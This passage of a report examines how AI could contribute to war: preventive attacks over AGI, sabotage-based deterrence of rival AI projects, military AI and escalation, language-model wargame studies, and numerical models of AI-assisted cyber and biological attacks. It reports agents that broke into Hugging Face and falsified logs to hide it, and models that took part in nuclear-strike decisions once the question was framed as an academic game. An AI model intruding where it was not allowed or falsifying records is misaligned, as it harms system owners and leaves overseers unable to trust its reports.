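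Fearon himself disagrees, and argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, written 30 years after his article on war, that AGI is unlikely to let any state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To disarm one, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A country under threat could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its submarines into a large lake. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities.

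Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weak state can win if it cares more about the prize.

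Fearon's argument is a strong reply to the fear of conquest, but it doesn't cover every war. He accepts that AGI could help an attacker seize territory that matters less to a nuclear power, or that belongs to a country without nuclear weapons. The countermeasures he describes also take time. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that condense a decade of AI progress into a year, which might leave a rival too little time to respond. Fearon answers that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production and trained troops. On that view, power would shift over years, and a rival could adapt before the shift was complete.

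The state that builds AGI first may not gain the most from it. RAND (2026) describes the competition as five separate races, including those to develop AGI, turn AI into military power and adopt AI across the economy. A country could lead in one race and trail in another.

### What governments believe

A government could start a preventive war over an advantage that its rival would never have gained. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how close it is or what it can do. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the leaders of a nuclear state may attack if they are convinced he is wrong.

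Leaders have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did neither, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are weak evidence of what one nuclear power would do to another.

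Doubt about a coming shift in power can prevent an attack. In the two-period example, suppose the declining state is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall by 0.4 or stay the same. If nothing changes, a war tomorrow is still worth 0.6, so waiting is more attractive than it would be if the shift were certain. The state attacks only if it is more than 75% sure that the shift is coming. Few governments could be that sure about AGI. But RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty can also encourage an attack, since a government that doesn't know what its rival is about to gain may imagine the worst.

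Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is the main danger. She argues that a long period of guessing at each other's progress invites states to miscalculate, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads companies and governments to cut corners. In the 2013 race model, openness about capabilities raises the risk of an accident, which complicates both arguments. Publishing how close two rivals are might therefore make war less likely but an unsafe system more likely. A policy of openness would also need to limit what the rivals do with the information.

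The newsletter Import AI draws another dilemma from RAND's research on preventive attack. Telling policymakers how powerful AI may become seems obviously right, but leaders who believe the warning may be more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution, since somebody else could tell them later, perhaps during a crisis.

Some leaders may not want to attack even if they expect AGI. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies do the expensive research, copy the results and try to apply them better. Sabotage would then destroy something China hoped to use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI system built by a private company.

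Most RAND analysts who have studied the question don't expect a preventive war over AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of such a war low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology can do, while a state without it would have to go to war based on a forecast. Because no state has had AGI, their judgement rests on political reasoning rather than a count of past cases.

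### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They argue that a state racing for superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of the system, and gains overwhelming power over its rivals if it keeps control. Its rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and states that knew this would not try to build one.

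A rival could start with espionage and move to covert sabotage, for instance by having an insider corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could launch an overt cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think defence is impractical, because no one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. In their view, the great powers are already vulnerable to each other in this way, even if they do not realise it.

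The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what counts as a provocation. A missile launch is a distinct act that satellites can detect within minutes, whereas AI progress is gradual. A data centre used to train a dangerous system may look the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions. If two governments draw the line in different places, one may attack a project that the other considers harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on escalation steps, allow inspections, and perhaps use AI inspectors that could check a project without revealing its secrets. Brundage would likewise tie any threat of force to the breach of a clear safety standard. Both proposals require cooperation between rivals that, under MAIM, are also preparing to sabotage each other.

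Another problem is that covert sabotage can be hard to tell from an accident. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for sabotage. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve, and it may retaliate against an innocent country if it makes the opposite mistake. Mueller notes that a state that expects to attack undetected is hard to deter with threats of punishment.

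*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that working deterrence would prevent a race, but warns that if developers get better at stopping hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat and the situation would be dangerously unstable. As a partial answer, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could develop better cyberattacks and agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. This would leave the data centres open to criminals and terrorists as well.

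An attack also might not stop an AI programme for long. A missile can destroy chips, but the researchers may survive, and copies of the model may be stored elsewhere. Mueller argues that crippling America's large AI industry by force would take more than a few small strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a model for covert sabotage, but Iran kept enriching uranium afterwards. In the two-period example, war settles the dispute for good. An attack that delays a programme by only a few months is worth much less and might have to be repeated, with a risk of wider war each time.

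Other critics reject the threats of preventive war themselves. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare against AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Resilience is the better choice unless one fears a monopoly by a single state more than a needless attack. It looks safer given the doubts about whether any lead would be decisive, but it would be expensive. Mueller also warns that an attacker can pick whichever weak point the defender has left.

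### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments both now treat leadership in AI as a strategic imperative, according to RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its policy has been inconsistent. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits, then let sales resume a few months later. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

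On the bargaining account, chip controls that slow China down could give Washington less reason to fear being overtaken. But they also worsen China's prospects, which could give Beijing more reason to act before the gap grows. It isn't obvious which country is in decline. The United States leads in frontier AI models, but China's economy and navy have grown faster for decades. Each government could believe that its rival will become relatively stronger over time, and so see a case for acting early.

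Taiwan makes the AI rivalry more dangerous because it produces most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. Both sides might hold back because a war could destroy the chip factories. But China would have less to lose if it can't buy their best chips anyway, and the United States would have less to lose if it builds enough factories at home, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Fearon says AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. He notes that those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, so AI would worsen an existing weakness.

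Some attacks on AI facilities would occur during wars that began for other reasons. Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or pressure its government. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The strikes show that data centres have become military targets, but the conflict did not begin as an attempt to prevent AGI.

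The United States and China were rivals long before the race for AI, so a war between them would not by itself be evidence that AI had caused it. To measure AI's contribution, an analyst would first need to know how likely war would have been without AI. Fearon writes that even AGI could not predict whether the two countries will be at war in 2028, because too much depends on events and decisions that nobody can observe.

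## Military AI and escalation in a crisis

AI could also contribute to a war unrelated to the race to develop it. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are close to fighting over an island or a border, and each uses AI to watch the other's forces, check for signs of attack, advise its leaders and steer its drones. None of this requires superintelligence. Even if neither government wants a war, one of these systems could help start one by making a mistake, or by working so well that it frightens the other side.

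Armed forces are still introducing military AI, so the evidence consists mostly of arguments, past accidents and simulated games. In 2024 CNAS judged that existing AI did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risks in any single field, at least not obviously.

### Finding hidden missiles

Nuclear-armed states put some of their missiles on submarines and trucks that keep moving, so they can still strike back after an attack. AI could make these missiles easier to find by picking out the faint sound of a submarine in hours of sonar recordings, or the shape of a launcher in thousands of satellite images.

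An attacker has to find nearly all of a country's mobile launchers. Suppose the country has 40, and its rival has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The rival then has only a 1.5% chance of locating all 40. If AI raises the chance for each launcher to 99%, the chance of locating all 40 rises to 67%.

Fearon's doubts about whether a disarming attack could succeed still apply. But the country that owns the launchers doesn't know how well its rival can track them. If it fears the worst during a crisis, it might let commanders in the field fire without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Either step makes accidental war more likely.

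Better tracking could also calm a crisis, because a government that can see its rival's launchers in their garages has less reason to expect an attack soon. However, the same images would help that government target the launchers. The rival can use AI too, for example to plan the launchers' routes and place decoys.

### Warnings, speed and trust

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five. He was right. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the false alarm. If the system had sent its warnings straight to commanders, Petrov would have had no chance to question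 them first.

Leaders are more likely to believe an alarm if they already expect an attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If leaders think the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10,000, an alarm has only a 9% chance of being real. In a severe crisis they might put the chance at 1 in 100, and the same alarm would then seem 91% likely to be real. Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when acting on it would do the most harm.

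AI could make false alarms rarer by comparing data from many sensors. If software also checks in one minute what used to take analysts ten, leaders gain nine minutes to think. But they may lose that time, because a rival that also speeds up its forces can strike sooner. Nobody can test a warning system on a real nuclear attack, so any estimate of its accuracy will always be partly a guess.

Leaders may also trust the machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The system had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles, and the crews had very little time to question it.

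Promises to keep people in charge only partly address this problem. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). An AI system can still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

Machine advice also has advantages, since software doesn't get tired or angry and can suggest explanations that a frightened staff has missed. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) accept this but point out that speed and lack of emotion can also be weaknesses. In a crisis, leaders often need to imagine the opponent's position or slow events down until tempers cool.

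### Autonomous weapons that react to each other

Two automated systems can each follow sensible rules and still produce a disaster together. On 6 May 2010, a single large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading algorithms, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding, all in less than half an hour. Chin uses this crash as a historical parallel for gradual loss of control, and it is also a good parallel for armed drones. If one side's drones treat a sudden turn as an attack and fire, and the other side's drones fire back, a battle could be under way before any officer has reviewed the situation.

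Armed forces can't undo a missile strike the way stock exchanges can cancel some trades, but they could pause fighting the way exchanges pause trading. For instance, they could make drones withdraw after a first exchange of fire until a person has reviewed the incident.

Uncrewed weapons may also make a clash less likely to escalate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said the strike might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But the absence of a crew could also tempt governments to take more risks with drones than they would with pilots.

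### Language models as leaders

Researchers have tested AI advice by having language models play the leaders in simulated crises. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the early experiments, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Each of five models played each of three scenarios ten times.

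Of the four models that developers had trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of nuclear attacks among the four, at 0.21% of actions in the scenario that began without a conflict. The eight countries together took nearly 600 actions per game, so this rate amounts to 1.2 nuclear attacks in an average game. A version of GPT-4 without the safety training chose a nuclear attack about 7% of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

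These figures are hard to interpret without a human comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to three OpenAI models and to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The scenario was a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, with no nuclear options.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon pick targets. The personalities of the simulated people had little effect on the models' choices, and a team of pacifists behaved much like a team of "aggressive sociopaths".

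*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

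At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear moves into all-out war. Under Payne's rules, a nuclear move had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the player had chosen, and only that player was told it was an accident.

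GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never beat another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

The rules also rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more aggressive action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that conceded usually lost territory, and nuclear war did not kill anyone the player cared about. The 95% figure is therefore as much a result of the game's design as of the models' behavior.

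In a later experiment without that reward, models chose to use nuclear weapons much less often. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

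| Study | Models | Amount of play | Nuclear use | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 games | 0 to 0.21% of actions with safety training, about 7% without | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 3 | 80 games for each set-up | Not an option | 214 experts in 48 teams |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | In 95% of games | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | Under 2% of answers on escalation | None |

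The nuclear rates in the table are not directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions and a multiple-choice question only one. Results also vary within the same format. In *Managing Escalation*, adding fewer than 50 words that told a small model to consider ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that the alarm about these models is premature. Their result is encouraging for careful users, but a careless or aggressive user could presumably push a model toward escalation just as easily.

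A model's advice in a crisis can depend on the language it reasons in and how the question is framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a crisis and asked each for one final decision. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, as Jensen and colleagues note. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the strike as a move in an academic game.

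### What the games cannot show

None of these experiments can show how likely a state is to start a nuclear war. A real leader has rivals, generals, voters and a family, and may be terrified. Payne suggests that such fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack it. No one seriously proposes letting a language model decide whether to start a nuclear war. Because no humans played the same nuclear games, it is also unclear whether the models are more aggressive than people would be.

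The games are better evidence about the quality of the models' advice. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions on escalation. For 24% of those questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But a model that recommends restraint in one run and a nuclear threat in another is unreliable whichever answer is right, and an official who asks only once would not see the inconsistency.

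### Intrusions that nobody ordered

An AI agent might also break into another country's computers without orders from any government. If the victim mistook this for the start of a state attack, it might retaliate against a government that knew nothing about the intrusion. The risk is greatest for systems that control nuclear weapons, because spying on such a system can look the same as preparing to disable it.

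In 2026 AI agents began carrying out intrusions of this kind. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had also probed US government sites.

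None of these incidents caused an international crisis, probably because of who was involved. Australia blamed an OpenAI agent rather than the United States, an ally with no evident reason to attack a health portal. The agents that probed American government sites came from an American company. None of the known targets was a military network. The cases show that agents can enter systems without permission, but they provide little evidence of how a hostile government would react.

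They do give some idea of how long it can take to identify the culprit. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. A week's delay did little diplomatic harm in this case. If the target had been a Chinese missile-warning network during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing might have had to decide how to respond within hours, perhaps with falsified logs as its main evidence.

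These incidents may also make a future one less dangerous. A government that finds an intruder in its network now has a plausible innocent explanation, and so a reason to ask before it retaliates. But a state that had ordered an attack could use the same explanation as an excuse.

### The US–China incident channel

Direct communication would help two governments tell accidents from attacks. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

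The announcement omitted most of the details the channel would need to work. It gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Progress since then has been modest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes the channel as still only a plan.

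Specialists who spoke to VOA differed on what should trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer calls, but it might exclude an intrusion into a military network that does no visible damage, which could be the most dangerous incident.

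Triolo also pointed out that a government can only pass on a warning if it has received one, so both countries would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents. SB 53 and the European code of practice give companies days or weeks to report, which is too long for this purpose.

The other side also has to believe the message. In Payne's games, only the player who suffered an accident knew it was one, and a liar could have claimed an accident just as easily. A government could make the claim more convincing by shutting the agent down at once and handing over its records. But those records might reveal how the model works or which weaknesses it exploited, and the government would have to rely on its main rival in AI to keep them confidential. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

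### Whether these routes count as geopolitical risk

Most of these routes fall outside geopolitical risk as Chin defines it, because they come from using AI rather than from the race to develop it. An unauthorized intrusion fits better under cyber offence or loss of control, depending on whether anyone could have stopped the agent. Chin groups autonomous weapons with cyber offence, but they fit less well there because the scheme treats cyber offence as intentional, and two drone fleets could start a battle that nobody intended.

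False warnings and bad advice fit Chin's scheme even less well, because none of its six risks consists specifically of a model failing at a task people wanted it to do. The scheme has no obvious place for a malfunction with geopolitical results, such as a false alarm that starts a nuclear war.

Missile tracking comes closest to Chin's category. The system works as its owner intended and harms nobody directly, and war follows only if the rival reacts out of fear. War would then be a second-order effect, but it would result from using AI, so this case meets only half of Chin's definition.

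It is easier to test an AI system for malfunctions than to test for a rival's fear. A developer can check whether its agents break into systems they were told to leave alone, and an armed force can check whether its advisory software gives the same answer when asked the same question twice.

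## How misuse and loss of control are put into numbers

The most developed numerical models of AI misuse are of cyberattacks. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built nine of them, and they show how the method works when analysts have some data. Researchers have also estimated the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks. They have much less data on loss of control, so those figures depend far more on judgement.

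### The risk equation

SaferAI's models all use the same equation:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability that every step succeeds × harm per success

Risk here means expected harm, usually over one year. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attack hospitals 100 times a year. They have to enter the network (probability 0.5), reach the patient records (0.4) and encrypt them before anyone notices (0.1). Each successful attack costs $10 million. All three steps succeed in 2% of attempts, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the risk is:

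100 × 0.02 × $10 million = $20 million a year

If an AI model doubles the last probability to 0.2, the risk rises from the $20 million baseline to $40 million, so the uplift from AI is $20 million. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, the risk would be $80 million, because the factors multiply.

The equation also shows that AI help can raise the risk most at the steps where attackers now fail most often. Attackers already get into the network half the time, so a perfect tool for that step could only double the risk, while a perfect tool for the last step, where they now succeed one time in ten, would multiply it by ten.

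### The six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out SaferAI's method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The first step is to choose scenarios. In their cyber example, combining the types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities, far too many to model, so they keep the ones that are realistic, common in past records and likely to change with AI.

The second step breaks each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate. For misuse, it splits the frequency of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, because AI could enable new people to attack or help existing attackers work faster. The steps of a cyberattack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts hackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but a model with very specific steps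 is more likely to miss a route a real attacker would take.

Third, the analysts set a baseline by estimating every quantity as if attackers had no useful AI. They use incident reports, crime statistics and case studies, then ask a specialist to review the result. To test whether such reviews work, SaferAI falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

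Fourth, they choose key risk indicators, which are measurable facts about an AI model that help estimate the quantities in the risk model. SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap and work on any AI model. It considered more than 20 and chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

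Fifth, experts estimate the uplift. They might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain piece of malware if it had full access to a model that could solve Cybench tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two limits. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. Repeating the question for about five levels of difficulty links benchmark scores to risk, so analysts can assess a new AI model from its score without convening the experts again.

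The last step combines all these estimates into a single range for the risk.

### Bayesian networks and random sampling

SaferAI arranges the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. In the cyber models, the probability of each step depends on the benchmark score and on success at the previous step.

A network can also include alternative routes. If attackers can enter by tricking an employee (probability 0.3) or by exploiting a software flaw (0.2), and can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is:

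0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.44

If the attackers can try only one route, the second no longer adds to their chances in this way.

Analysts can update a Bayesian network when new evidence arrives, and they can include a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, that affects several steps. But the networks quickly become hard to fill in. A step that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions could need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates for these networks. SaferAI therefore keeps its networks fairly simple.

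SaferAI combines the experts' ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. Suppose the probability of the last step in the hospital example is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and the cost of a successful attack is equally likely to be $5 million or $15 million. The four combinations give annual risks of $5 million, $15 million, $15 million and $45 million. The average is still $20 million, but there is now a 1 in 4 chance that the true figure is more than twice that.

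### Results for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of them. The increase was largest for phishing, because AI models can already research victims and write personalised emails. The estimated damage was even higher for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

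Human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates and then revise them, a process that took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

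Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

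In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The reason given in the simulated experts' estimates was that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But these estimates also tended to have narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out some of the very high values, which lowers the average even if AI changes nothing. The apparent reduction is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attackers less effective.

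Comparing the steps of an attack is probably more useful than looking at the totals. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining higher privileges on a computer than at moving through the network, but with late-2025 AI, moving through the network is harder. A company could use this to decide which step to defend, even if the estimate of total damage is wrong.

Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the overall change. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compared logarithms. For example, if AI doubles the number of attacks and quadruples their chance of success, the risk rises eightfold. Log 2 is a third of log 8, so the extra attacks account for a third of the increase and the higher chance of success accounts for the rest. No single factor was the main cause across all nine scenarios.

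GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. It combines case studies, a model of attackers' abilities and motives, and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. The respondents considered a world in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to exploit software flaws with code as good as the best hackers write. Under that assumption, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple, and expected damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Because these estimates assume AI provides the capability, a forecast would also have to include the probability that it does.

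### How far to trust the cyber models

SaferAI describes its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact figures to make decisions. It has not yet validated the models against real incidents. Doing so will be difficult because AI capabilities and criminal methods are changing at the same time, so a rise in attacks may have several causes. Some predictions are testable, though. One model predicts that a certain type of ransomware attack will become more common once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice.

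The models also assume that the main quantities are independent, which is probably wrong. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it. In the hospital example, if a high chance of success always came with a high cost per attack, only the $5 million and $45 million results would be possible, and the average risk would rise from $20 million to $25 million. SaferAI partly allows for such links by taking all the values in each run from the same expert, so that one person's pessimism affects every step, but this does not cover how criminals respond to profits.

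The models leave out how defenders respond. Companies that lose more money to hackers will spend more on security, and they can use AI to find flaws in their own software. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, without any safeguards. Both simplifications tend to make the estimates too high.

On the other hand, the models may miss the most destructive attacks. The experts give a range for the average damage, and people are poor at judging how much rare, extreme events add to an average. Murray and colleagues expect this to make the total too low and recommend modelling extreme events separately. This is a serious gap in a method meant for catastrophic risks, because a model could accurately estimate the damage in a typical year and still be of little use for estimating the chance of one attack that shuts down a national power grid.

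The benchmarks have also become outdated quickly. When SaferAI ran the models in October 2025, the best scores it used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated the company's cyber evaluations, including Cybench. Once an AI model can solve every task, a stronger one gets the same score, so the benchmark can no longer show whether the risk has grown. SaferAI plans to add other evidence, such as tests on simulated computer networks and records of real incidents.

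A more basic disagreement is whether to break the risk into steps at all. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that it would be more accurate to describe an AI model to security experts and ask them to estimate the total damage. They could allow for criminals chasing profits and companies improving their defences, which the equation leaves out. SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. The commenter answered that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the risk model itself, and asking only about the steps hides this.

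A defender choosing between safeguards needs estimates for the separate steps, but a regulator judging whether the total risk is tolerable may learn more from a direct estimate. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds and use the direct estimates to check its models.

### Biological attacks

Biological attacks are harder to model than cyberattacks, which criminals carry out every day, because there have been so few of them, and no terrorist has ever caused a pandemic. Their rarity does put an upper limit on the baseline risk, since a high annual risk would probably have produced more attacks by now.

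For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records for direct estimates of risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. With better safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

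Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level on the test until after 2030. Further testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 may have reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey. Experts who misjudged the pace of AI by at least five years may also have misjudged its effects, though this does not show that 1.5% is wrong. However, a model that gives good written answers to laboratory questions may not be much help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

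Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, has started from people's abilities instead. As Murray and colleagues describe his work, he estimates how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI, can measure the rise in ability directly. The analyst still has to judge how many of the people able to make such a virus would want to attack anyone, and whether a release would start an epidemic. Very few graduates are would-be terrorists, so a small error in estimating their number could change the result greatly.

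### Estimates in bands

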